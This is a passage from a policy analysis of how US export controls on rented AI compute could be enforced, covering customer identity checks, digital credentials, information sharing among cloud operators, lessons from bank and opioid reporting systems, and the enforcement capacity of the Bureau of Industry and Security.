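A compute utility would start with most of Invidem's disadvantages, because its customers would be few and spread across many countries. It also could not know which documents to collect until BIS defined "sufficient information." If BIS published a standard set of questions, operators could share the answers, and a private firm might build the service without a subsidy. A government that wanted every operator to use it would probably have to require it, as India did.

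### A file the customer carries

The other way to avoid repeated checks is a reusable digital credential, a signed electronic file that the customer keeps and shows to each provider. No central service needs to hold everyone's papers. For the Singapore company, it would work in four steps:

1. **Issuing.** An approved issuer checks the company's registration and confirms that the person applying may act for it. It writes the results into a file and signs the file with a secret digital key. The company stores the file in a digital wallet, software that also holds the company's own key.
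2. **Presenting.** The Malaysian operator asks for particular facts, such as the company's name and registration number, and sends a random number with the request. The company's wallet returns those facts and signs the random number, which prevents a thief from simply replaying an old answer.
3. **Verifying.** The operator uses the issuer's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the file. It then checks that the issuer is on the approved list, that the company's key made the new signature and that the credential has not expired.
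4. **Revoking.** If the facts change, the issuer marks the credential as invalid on a published status list. The operator looks up the credential there, ideally in a list that covers thousands of companies, so the issuer cannot tell which customer the operator is checking.

Revocation is the weak point for compute. If the Shanghai company replaces two directors six weeks into the rental, the issuer can't revoke the credential until it learns of the change. The operator then has to check the revocation list again, although it would normally have checked the credential only when it opened the account. A rule could require weekly checks during large rentals, which software could do at almost no cost, but it would be harder to make someone tell the issuer about the change.

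A credential also doesn't prevent split orders, and it might make them easier. Suppose BIS approves the company for up to 1,600 chips and puts that limit in a credential. The company could present it to five operators on the same day and rent 8,000 chips, because each operator would see a valid approval for 1,600. To prevent this, the operators would need a shared record of how much of the limit the company had already used, so they would still need a smaller version of the central service.

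### Business credentials in 2026

Companies that trade in financial markets often have a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that governments promoted after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to tell which companies owed money to whom. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the organizations that issue it. About three million companies and other bodies have an LEI, which typically costs about $50 to $100 a year. Anyone can search the records for free.

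In one respect, LEI records suit export control better than most ownership registries, which are designed to identify the natural persons behind a company. An LEI record gives the company's headquarters address, and the company is also asked to name its direct and ultimate parent companies, which normally have their own codes and addresses.

But "parent" here means a company that includes the customer in its consolidated accounts, the combined accounts of a corporate group. A fund with 40% of the shares often does not. Even a fund that can appoint most of the directors may not, because accounting rules let many investment funds record the value of a company without consolidating it. The Singapore company could therefore truthfully report that it has no parent in this sense, even if BIS considered the Shanghai company its parent. Companies can also decline to name a parent for certain reasons,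 including legal obstacles.

GLEIF has also developed a digital credential based on the code, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), and published its rules for issuers in late 2022. An issuer approved by GLEIF gives a company its credential, and the company can then have credentials issued to the people who act for it. An operator could confirm that the person ordering 800 chips is the Singapore company's finance director, which would help against stolen accounts and impostors. Few companies seem to use the vLEI so far. Its technical format also differs from that of the European wallets, so an operator might need software for both.

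The European Union is moving faster on credentials for people. Under a 2024 regulation, each member country must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks and some other businesses will have to accept it about a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate European Business Wallet that companies could use to store and exchange official documents and prove who may sign on their behalf. Public bodies would have to accept it. The proposal does not appear to have become law, and even if it had, a Malaysian operator would have no duty to use the wallet.

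American guidance is further from what a compute provider needs. In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the fourth revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines, which set levels of confidence for establishing who a person is online and now cover wallets. The guidelines would help an operator check a director's passport remotely, but they do not cover whether the director's company has a parent in China. There also seems to be no federal credential for companies.

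### Can competitors compare customers?

To catch the split order, someone has to know that both operators are serving the same company. The operators could tell each other, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors may share. If they exchanged the names of large customers and the amounts they buy, they could use the information to divide up the market or keep prices high. They would also take a legal risk by agreeing to refuse a customer, even one that each could lawfully refuse on its own.

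The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have said that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise concerns. Egan and Heim found some encouragement in this and wanted similar guidance for compute. The comparison is limited because the address of a hacker's server has little to do with price, while a customer's order for 400 chips would be useful to a competitor's sales team. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been companies' main source of advice on what was allowed.

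Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, which lets two operators find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. In a simple version, each operator scrambles its customer codes with a secret key and sends the scrambled codes to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The operators then compare the results. A code on both lists produces the same value because the order of scrambling makes no difference.

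This works only if both operators use the same code for the customer, so requiring large renters to have an LEI would help. If the Shanghai company used a different front company for each half of the order, the operators would find no match unless they also compared ultimate parents, which they are least likely to know. An operator could also cheat by adding its competitor's suspected customers to its own list and seeing which ones matched. A match would show only that the operators share a customer, so adding up the chips would take a further calculation.

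A neutral counter would be simpler. Each operator would send it the customer's code, the parent's code if known and the TPP rented. The counter would add up the TPP and tell the operators only when the total passed 12,000,000. Each operator would still learn that its customer was buying elsewhere, but not where or on what terms. An agency could do the counting, but it would then hold data on every large customer.

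Privacy law also constrains sharing. European data protection rules cover information about people, so they apply to the names and passport numbers of a company's directors but usually not to its chip count. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally lets cloud companies give customer records, other than the content of communications, to private parties, but it restricts voluntary disclosure to the government much more tightly. American operators might therefore find it easier to share records with a private counter than with BIS, at least until Congress changed the law. Their customer contracts may still forbid sharing with either.

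### How banks share suspicions

Congress gave American banks legal protection for this kind of exchange after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of involvement in money laundering or terrorism. Before sharing, a bank must file a notice with FinCEN, which must be renewed every year, and take reasonable steps to confirm that the other institution has done the same. Both must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to report a customer or close an account. The law protects a bank that follows these rules from lawsuits over the disclosure. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank cannot reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

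Compute providers are not financial institutions, so they cannot use section 314(b). Congress could write a similar provision for them, aimed at export violations. It would need to state explicitly that the protection from liability covers antitrust claims, which matter more among a few large cloud companies than among thousands of banks.

Singapore has a more structured system called COSMIC, a digital platform that the Monetary Authority of Singapore opened in April 2024. Six large banks use it to share information about suspicious corporate customers, concentrating on misuse of companies such as shell companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank can ask another about a customer, offer information without being asked, or post an alert to all the members, but only if the customer shows enough warning signs. The law protects banks that follow the rules.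 Sharing was voluntary at first.

COSMIC also tries to prevent one bank's suspicion from spreading to the other five and closing all of an innocent company's accounts, a risk that section 314(b) largely leaves to the banks. A member is expected to make its own assessment and give the customer a chance to explain before ending the relationship. Compute customers would need the same protection, because so few operators can supply thousands of advanced chips that a shared warning could put an AI company out of business.

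Neither arrangement would necessarily catch the split order, because both depend on a bank already having a suspicion. An order for 400 chips from a company with an ordinary website and a clean record may not raise one. To detect it, whoever counts the orders has to collect information on customers nobody suspects, which is the kind of collection privacy law restricts most. Five Dutch banks tried this by pooling payment data through a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. They scaled the project back from 2024, largely because a new EU anti-money-laundering regulation would restrict such sharing mostly to higher-risk cases.

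An exception is easier to justify for compute. A counter that started at, say, 200 chips would cover far fewer customers than a payments system, and it would need a company code and a chip count instead of a record of people's spending. But the threshold matters, because a customer that knew it could avoid being counted by renting 160 chips from each of five operators, for a total of 800.

### Identity, ownership and risk

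These tools are good at establishing that a company exists and that a particular person may act for it. An operator could rely on a utility or a credential for this and check only that the result was current. That would leave open who controls the company, whom it works for and how much compute it already has. Invidem supplied only what it called "generic" KYC information, according to The Paypers, and banks still had to assess each customer's risk themselves.

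| Tool | What it can establish about the Singapore company | What it leaves open | Would it reveal the split order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC utility | Its registration, directors and declared owners | The fund's investors, if the manager won't name them, and whether the company is a risk | Only if the utility noticed that both operators had bought the file and asked how much each was supplying |
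| LEI record | Its official name, headquarters and any parent that consolidates its accounts | A parent that controls it without consolidating it | No, but it gives both operators the same code |
| vLEI or business wallet | That the person placing the order may act for it | The purpose of the order | No |
| Sharing suspicions, as banks do | That another operator has concerns | Whether those concerns are justified | Only if one operator was already suspicious |
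| Neutral counter | Its total compute across participating operators | Who is behind the company | Yes, if both orders are large enough to count |

An official-looking credential can also make operators less careful. A front company can have a genuine registration, real directors and a valid LEI. Its wallet would pass every technical test, and a busy salesperson might take the result as approval. Credentials should therefore state what the issuer checked and when, and flag any unexplained shareholders. Operators should also keep some responsibility for ownership errors, as they would when relying on a reseller's file.

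Even a perfect counter would have limited legal effect under the present rule. If it showed that the Singapore company had 800 chips in two places, each operator would know the total, but neither would be supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP from one data center or a linked group. BIS could write to both operators and require licenses for those customers. To fix the problem generally, BIS would have to count the compute that a restricted-country company receives from all providers, and require a license from any operator that knew the combined total was over the threshold. Operators and their suppliers could use their comments on the rule to ask BIS to settle how compute is counted and what legal protection they would have when sharing the figures.

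## What should providers report, and when do reports become useful?

BIS could count all the compute a customer rents from different operators only if someone sent it the figures. The November 2026 rule requires few reports, and none routinely covers the customers who rent the chips. A broader reporting duty could take four forms, and American banks have experience with three of them.

### Four kinds of report

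A provider could report every customer whose compute use exceeds a threshold. Banks do this for cash by sending FinCEN a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in a day. Compute providers already count chip-hours for billing, so software could write most of the report, and nobody would have to judge whether the customer was suspicious. But almost all the customers reported would be innocent.

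A provider could instead report only customers it finds suspicious. Banks do this with suspicious activity reports, and Egan and Heim's scheme, which uses high-risk profiles, is similar. Each report takes more work, because an employee has to investigate the customer and explain the concern. The agency learns why the provider is suspicious, but it gets no report on a customer that has fooled the provider.

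Periodic summaries, such as the six-monthly regional figures that Heim and Egan wanted, would give the agency only totals. They take little work to prepare and reveal little about individual companies, which would answer much of the privacy objection. But the Singapore company's 800 chips would appear as Singaporean demand, and the agency would not know which company to investigate.

The last option is for providers to keep records until the government asks for them. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators request information from thousands of banks at once. FinCEN sends the banks a list of suspects, and the banks search their records for matching accounts. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects that year and received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per subject. The system works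 well once investigators have a name, but they need another way to identify suspects in the first place.

| Report | What the provider has to do | What the agency learns about the Singapore order |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer above a threshold | Send billing and identity data, mostly by software | The company's name and its 800 chips, plus its owners if the form asks for them |
| Suspicion only | Investigate the customer and explain the concern | That nobody will name the fund's investors, unless the operator accepts the manager's letter |
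| Periodic summary | Add up usage by country or type of customer | That Singaporean customers rented 800 more chips |
| Records held until requested | Keep the file and search it when asked | Everything in the file, once the agency suspects the company or the fund |

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose cloud providers have 100,000 customers in total, and restricted-country companies secretly control 20 of them. Screening catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but a 1% false-positive rate would be good for screening that has to infer hidden ownership.

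Providers would correctly report 18 customers, but they would also report 1% of the 99,980 innocent ones, or about 1,000. Fewer than 2% of the reports would be right, even though the screening classifies 99% of customers correctly. If each report takes an analyst two days, the 1,018 reports would keep about nine people busy for a year. With a 5% error rate, which worried Heim and colleagues in software that classifies workloads, the agency would need about 46 analysts, and only one report in 280 would be right.

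Now suppose providers screen only their 1,000 largest customers, and these include 15 of the 20, because a company that wants to train large models has to rent a lot of chips.

| | Screen all 100,000 | Screen the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of concern in the group | 20 | 15 |
| Correct reports | 18 | About 14 |
| False reports | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 1.8% | 58% |
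| Analyst-days | About 2,040 | About 47 |
| Customers of concern missed, out of 20 | 2 | 6 or 7 |

Screening everyone would catch four or five more customers of concern, but finding each one would take about 440 extra analyst-days, or two years of one person's work. That effort could be worthwhile against hackers, who may need only one server. It is hard to justify for a rule that starts at about 750 chips, because a customer that rents ten chips cannot reach that total unless it has many more elsewhere.

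The result depends heavily on the assumption that 15 of the 20 customers of concern are among the largest. If evaders learned to split their orders and only five remained in that group, nearly a third of the reports would still be right, but the agency would hear about fewer than a quarter of the customers of concern. It could not detect this change from the reports alone.

Providers could also ask customers a follow-up question before reporting them. Suppose the answers cleared nine in ten of the innocent customers and wrongly cleared one in ten of the guilty ones. Screening everyone would then produce about 16 correct reports and 100 false ones, which one analyst could read in about a year. But providers would have to make 1,018 inquiries, and a front company whose papers are good enough to pass the first check may well pass the second.

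### What investigators do with banks' reports

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million currency reports. At two days of review each, the suspicious activity reports alone would occupy about 44,000 analysts. Investigators therefore mostly search the reports for people they already suspect. FinCEN says 464 agencies have access to its search tool. It counted more than 63.9 million searches of the data in 2025, most of them through other agencies' own systems.

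Nobody seems to have measured the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators read. FinCEN's review doesn't give a figure. Sources for a 2020 investigation by BuzzFeed News and its partners claimed that nobody reads most of the reports, but this was their impression.

The evidence on currency reports is better. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal. This figure could be too low, because some agencies use their own systems, or too high, because a user can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any. When GAO included the other systems for 2023, agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during that year. Old reports rarely became useful later. After nine years, agencies had opened 7.6% of those from 2014.

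A reporting requirement can have some value even if nobody reads the reports, because attempts to avoid it can be noticed. Officials told GAO that banks notice when criminals split up deposits to avoid currency reports. Financial institutions recorded this more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. A reporting threshold for compute could expose evaders in the same way, but only if someone can see the separate orders they place to stay below it.

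Almost all the agencies GAO surveyed had used currency reports, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought this would have been about as efficient. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators opened only about 35 cases a year from currency reports between 2020 and 2022, while financial institutions filed 20.6 million of them in 2022.

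Suspicious activity reports started about one in ten new IRS criminal investigations in 2025. Bank reports of all kinds started 11.7%, and nearly nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report. That is a substantial contribution, but the IRS investigates financial crime, where banks see much of the evidence. Compute providers see much less of the evidence that a customer has a hidden parent company.

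Banks get little feedback partly because law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether reports are useful, as GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found. Banks also have reasons to keep filing reports of little value. They are allowed to exempt some regular cash customers from currency reports, but large banks told GAO that exemptions take more time, cost more and carry more compliance risk than filing. An exemption for low-risk compute customers would fail in the same way if claiming it took providers more paperwork than reporting the customer.

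The currency report form has 57 fields. About three-quarters of agencies rarely or never used the industry code, while 94% used account numbers at least occasionally. Once a field is on a form, banks may keep collecting the information for years without anyone checking whether investigators want it.

### Efforts to cut bank reporting

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and led to at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the Treasury to raise the thresholds for all these reports in line with inflation.

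FinCEN has concentrated on banks' compliance programs, and a rule it proposed in April would give banks more freedom to focus on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). Treasury officials argued that the present system too often measures success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). But the proposal does not revise the requirements for suspicious activity or currency reports (Mondaq, *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, 2026). If adopted, it might reduce unnecessary reports indirectly by changing what bank examiners punish.

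In November 2026 FinCEN also abandoned a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments (Keely, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, 2026). The proposal would have lowered the threshold from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). A compute rule that required reports on thousands of ordinary customers would repeat a design the Treasury is trying to move away from in banking.

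### How penalties can hide the useful reports

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Takáts (2006) explained why banks might report too much. In his model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction, sees an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering, and then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

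In the model, a bank facing a very low fine saves its money and reports nothing. A moderate fine makes it worth monitoring transactions and reporting those that look bad. If the fine is high enough, the bank also reports transactions that look innocent, because they might not be. Once it reports everything, the government is no better informed than if it had received no reports. As the fine increases, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall back to where they started.

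The bank starts reporting innocent-looking customers when the expected fine for not reporting them exceeds the cost of filing. The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider. In the example of the 1,000 largest customers, about 977 pass the screening, and one or two of these, or roughly one in 650, are of concern. If the government discovers half of the unreported cases, a provider that clears a customer has about a one in 1,300 chance of a fine. The Singapore order could bring a penalty of $17,280,000. At that penalty, not reporting a cleared customer has an expected cost of about $13,000. If a report costs $100 to file, the provider has a financial incentive to report all 1,000 customers, and this holds for any fine above about $130,000.

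Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks consider the work they create for investigators. In the compute example, it would have to be about $13,000 to stop the defensive reports. A fee that large would also discourage providers from reporting customers they were unsure about, so lowering the fine looks more practical.

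Takáts found some support in American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks and similar institutions filed many more reports. Yet money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN worried that banks saw more reporting as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny." These national trends can't establish the cause. Investigators may also have moved from money laundering to terrorism after September 11, 2001.

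Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks reported more, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, while a fine for a missed case depends only on the outcome. Regulators might therefore get better reports from compute providers by inspecting their procedures than by raising the maximum fine.

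The model also assumes that a bank can't convey how suspicious it finds a transaction. Real bank reports contain a written explanation, and a compute report could also include the size of the order and a list of unanswered questions. An agency could then sort 1,000 defensive reports and read the 20 most worrying first. Providers could still exaggerate every case, so the agency would have to compare their claims with what it later found.

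### The opposite failure

Weak enforcement can also leave an agency with almost no reports, as it did before the Bank of Boston case. The bank pleaded guilty in February 1985 to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. Its $500,000 fine was only about 0.04% of that amount, but it led other banks to report more.

Such a small fine probably worked because banks had assumed nobody would enforce the law. The case is therefore better evidence for credible enforcement than for very large penalties. Egan and Heim note that customers also became more evasive after the fine, so the increase in reports overstates the gain in information.

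Bank of Boston had failed to file currency reports, which depend on the amount of cash involved, whereas Takáts was concerned with suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgment. A regulator can safely be strict about currency reports because a bank gains nothing by reporting a $4,000 deposit as a $12,000 one. Applied to compute, this would mean penalizing a provider that leaves out a large order or misstates its size, while protecting one that investigated an unusual customer and reached a reasonable but mistaken conclusion.

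### What the opioid data showed

American drug manufacturers and distributors must regularly report their sales of opioid painkillers to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A pharmacy could buy from several distributors, each of which saw only its own sales, but the DEA could add them up. No one can currently do this for customers who buy compute from several cloud providers. Even with accurate reports on every sale, however, an agency can still act too slowly.

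The agency's data became public in 2019, after *The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper went to court for it. The data showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, and that annual shipments rose by about half over the period. Separate reporting found that one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, had received nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years, which an analyst could have spotted without sophisticated software.

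The DEA made some use of the data. From 2005 it met with distributors to warn them about unusual customers, and in 2008 two of the largest settled claims that they had failed to report suspicious orders. McKesson paid $13.25 million and Cardinal Health paid $34 million. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had not used its data systems effectively. In 2020 GAO found that the DEA still did only limited analysis to look for problems before an investigation began.

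The agency handled reports of suspicious orders even worse. Distributors had to report these orders, but most sent the reports to local field offices. The inspector general found that the central database contained reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 companies. An investigator in one state might not have known that a distributor had already reported the same pharmacy owner in another state.

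The comparison with compute is imperfect. Doctors had prescribed many of the pills, and the DEA itself approved the number of pills manufacturers could make, so the agency faced harder decisions than picking out the largest numbers in its data. In 2016 Congress also made it harder for the agency to suspend a distributor's shipments immediately. Even so, the data were good enough to identify extreme cases years earlier. If BIS received a count of every customer's chips, it would still need staff to examine the counts and the authority to stop a rental.

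In 2018 the DEA began letting drug distributors see how many other distributors had recently sold a drug to the same customer, and Congress then required it to share more. A cloud operator that learned its customer was also renting compute elsewhere could ask about that order before signing a contract.

### What a useful report would contain

Operators could send a short factual report on each large order and add an explanation if something remained unresolved. For the 400 chips that the Malaysian operator supplies when the Singapore company splits its order, the report might contain:

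| Information | Entry for the Singapore company | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A standard company code | The company's legal entity identifier | To match the order with the other operator's report |
| Compute, location and dates | 400 H200s, or 6,332,800 TPP, for three months in Malaysia | To add up orders and see how long it has to act |
| Owners and ultimate parent | Founders 60%, a fund 40%, the fund's investors unknown | To find other renters with the same fund behind them |
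| Source of each answer | Registry for the shares, the manager's letter for the claim that no restricted-country company controls the fund | To separate facts the operator checked from claims it accepted |
| Unresolved concern | The manager refuses to name the investors | To know which question to ask |

The reporting threshold would have to be well below the license threshold to catch both halves of the split order, perhaps at the 200 chips suggested for a neutral counter. That would probably produce many more reports than the 23 in the example of the largest customers, so software should compare them first and send analysts only the orders that together exceed the license threshold or that have unexplained owners.

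Timing matters more for cloud reports than for most bank reports. The 2024 cloud proposal allowed 15 days after a transaction, so a sixth of a three-month rental could pass before an analyst saw anything. Large contracts usually take weeks to negotiate, so a provider could report when the customer asks for a price and correct the figures if the deal changes. The agency would then receive some reports on deals that fell through, but it could act before the chips were running.

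A standard report form should also be possible, because few companies rent out hundreds of advanced chips. Even among the hundreds of thousands of institutions that file with FinCEN, the ten largest filers sent about 48% of suspicious activity reports in 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). An agency dealing with a few dozen operators could call each one to say which reports had been useful, and after a year it could drop any field its analysts had not used.

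The agency should limit the number of reports to what its analysts can examine. If each report takes two days, two analysts could examine about 220 a year. If the comparison software sent them 1,000, the agency would need to raise the reporting threshold, hire more people or decide in advance which reports to ignore. It would also have to publish how many reports it had examined and how many had led to a license condition, a refusal or an investigation, so that Congress could judge whether the threshold was set correctly.

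## Does the Bureau of Industry and Security have the capacity to act on reports?

The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a House committee that its enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was defending a budget request, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of capacity. But government auditors, who had no such reason, have found BIS losing track of work it had already begun.

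### Money and people

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. That was $44 million more than the year before, but less than the $303 million BIS had requested (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A House Appropriations Committee bill would raise the bureau's funding, but Congress does not appear to have settled the amount.

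Kessler supplied the enforcement figures in the table, and the count of current positions comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

| | Latest figure | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $235 million (2026) | $450 million |
| Positions in the whole bureau | 585 funded, 52 of them vacant (end of fiscal year 2024) | 1,077 |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million and 299 positions (2026) | $301 million and 669 positions |
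| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 (2026) | 65 |

The bureau-wide staff count is two years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions "significant personnel turnover" since the start of 2025 but doesn't give the number of departures. BIS has since begun hiring agents and overseas officers with the extra money for 2026.

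The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days against a statutory benchmark of 90, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It is hard to tell whether demand is falling, because GAO counted 37,943 applications in 2023 and an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the 2024 total above 45,000. GAO did find that applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while the unit that reviews them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 a year to about 174.

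BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. In these checks, officials confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine or that it is using a product as promised. Only 54 took place before the product shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of all the checks, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of these officers at 12 that June. Each officer would have done about 135 checks a year, or nearly three a week. At that pace, an officer may have time to count machines in a warehouse but has little time to find out who controls a fund.

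The staff shortage has been worst in the region where the November 2026 rule requires the most staff. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* says that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though this seems to describe the position before the recent hiring. Four of the five countries with new destination controls are in that region.

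FinCEN and BIS each had a budget of roughly $190 million in fiscal year 2024. FinCEN had only about 300 employees but could take in millions of reports because hundreds of other agencies search its data and do most of the investigating. BIS has to read its own filings, decide on licenses, inspect buyers and investigate violations, although the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations share some criminal cases. If BIS copied FinCEN's reporting system without FinCEN's outside users, far fewer people would be available to notice a useful report.

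### What the November 2026 rule will add

The rule will bring BIS several kinds of filing, and most of them require a decision or an investigation.

| Filing | Timing | Work for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| License applications from data centers already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold | License needed by February 17, 2027 | Review the customers, their compute and their ultimate parents |
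| License applications for new chips | Continuing | Decide whether the data center is likely to divert chips or rent them to restricted customers |
| Reports on chips sent to US-headquartered companies in the five listed countries | Monthly | Record the shipments and look for odd quantities or recipients |
| Reports on use of the recommender-system exception | When a supplier uses it | Judge whether the system qualifies |
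| Voluntary disclosures of past violations | Whenever a company comes forward | Reconstruct who used the chips, possibly back to 2023 |
| Public comments | By January 19, 2027 | Read them and decide whether to change the rule |

There seems to be no public estimate of the total workload. The nearest comparison is BIS's forecast of about 1,000 extra license applications a year after it ended the special status of foreign chip factories in China, which would add about 3% to the number of applications in 2025. The monthly reports should be manageable, since a supplier that ships every month would file 12 a year. Voluntary disclosures could take much longer to review, because one operator's disclosure might cover years of rentals to several customers.

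Operators of existing data centers would have to apply to BIS by December 17, 2026, four weeks after the rule took effect, to get a decision before their deadline if reviews take the 2025 average of 62 days. They would need to identify every large customer's ultimate parent in those four weeks. Difficult cases probably take longer than average, so an operator could lose the right to keep serving a customer because of a slow review. Public comments arrive during the same weeks, and some of the same officials will probably have to answer them, review the applications and explain the rule to exporters.

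### Checks that BIS lost track of

The best evidence on how BIS handles its files is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The auditors examined all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS selected for exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports.

They found 99 checks still open in the bureau's case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Staff had failed to close the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. Two had been open for more than four years. Under BIS guidance, specialists should submit an unfavorable or inconclusive result to a supervisor within five days.

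Because of the delays, staff had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to an internal watch list in 13 cases, so those companies could have escaped closer scrutiny on their next purchase. In five cases, staff had not opened the investigative lead that the result called for. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only when the auditors told them. They then added the companies to the watch list or opened leads, and accepted the auditors' recommendations.

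The auditors mainly blamed weak supervision. A supervisor partly blamed the software, which cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so officials had to open each record to see its status. That explains some of the failure, but 642 checks over five years is about 128 a year, few enough to track in a spreadsheet. The same office's earlier audit of controls on Russia and Belarus also found that supervisors did not consistently enforce follow-up, so the China result looks less like an accident.

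The audit covered ordinary exports, not rented compute, in the years before the recent budget increases. Still, a report about a cloud customer would need similar follow-up. Someone would have to read it, rate it, warn the licensing staff and perhaps open a lead.

GAO found that BIS makes licensing decisions with the Defense, Energy and State departments but keeps the relevant information in several systems, some classified and some not. Energy officials said they did not always know that BIS had written a report on a foreign buyer's reliability. Officials at the reviewing agencies said they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, which would give them the full file. Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were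 redundant or irrelevant.

For the Singapore order, an operator's report about the undisclosed fund could be stored in one system while officials in another department reviewed a license for chips going to the same fund. The report would help only if BIS connected the two files.

### Who finds smuggled chips?

Prosecutors have brought several large chip cases since the beginning of 2025. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) cited the Texas and Florida prosecutions as evidence of what his enforcement unit can achieve with few people. Official accounts usually name the investigating agencies but seldom explain where the first lead came from.

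| Case | Allegation | Who first found it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up | An anonymous informant tipped off the Singapore authorities |
| California, August 2025 | Two people shipped Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia | Unclear; BIS and the FBI investigated |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China, using a company that claimed to be in real estate | Unclear; agents stopped two later shipments |
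| Texas, December 2025 | A network exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips | Unclear |
| New York, March 2026 | Three men conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia | Unclear; BIS jointly led the investigation |

Companies and outside researchers have found other violations. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. The discovery helped expose the weakness that BIS addressed in its foundry rule. The German company Bosch disclosed its own violations involving Huawei and paid about $36 million in June 2026, as Miller & Chevalier describe.

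None of the five cases in the table seems to have begun with a report from a cloud provider. This is weak evidence about whether such reports would work, because providers had no general duty to file them. The cases do show which facts exposed smugglers. The California company, for example, started up soon after the October 2022 controls and shipped to Southeast Asia, but its payments came from Hong Kong and China. An agency could learn this by comparing shipping and bank records, while a single seller would probably see only part of it.

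One of the accused in the New York case co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. These are still allegations, but a supplier's questions to data centers are of little use if a senior person at the supplier is helping the customer. BIS would need some way to check suppliers' reports against evidence from someone else.

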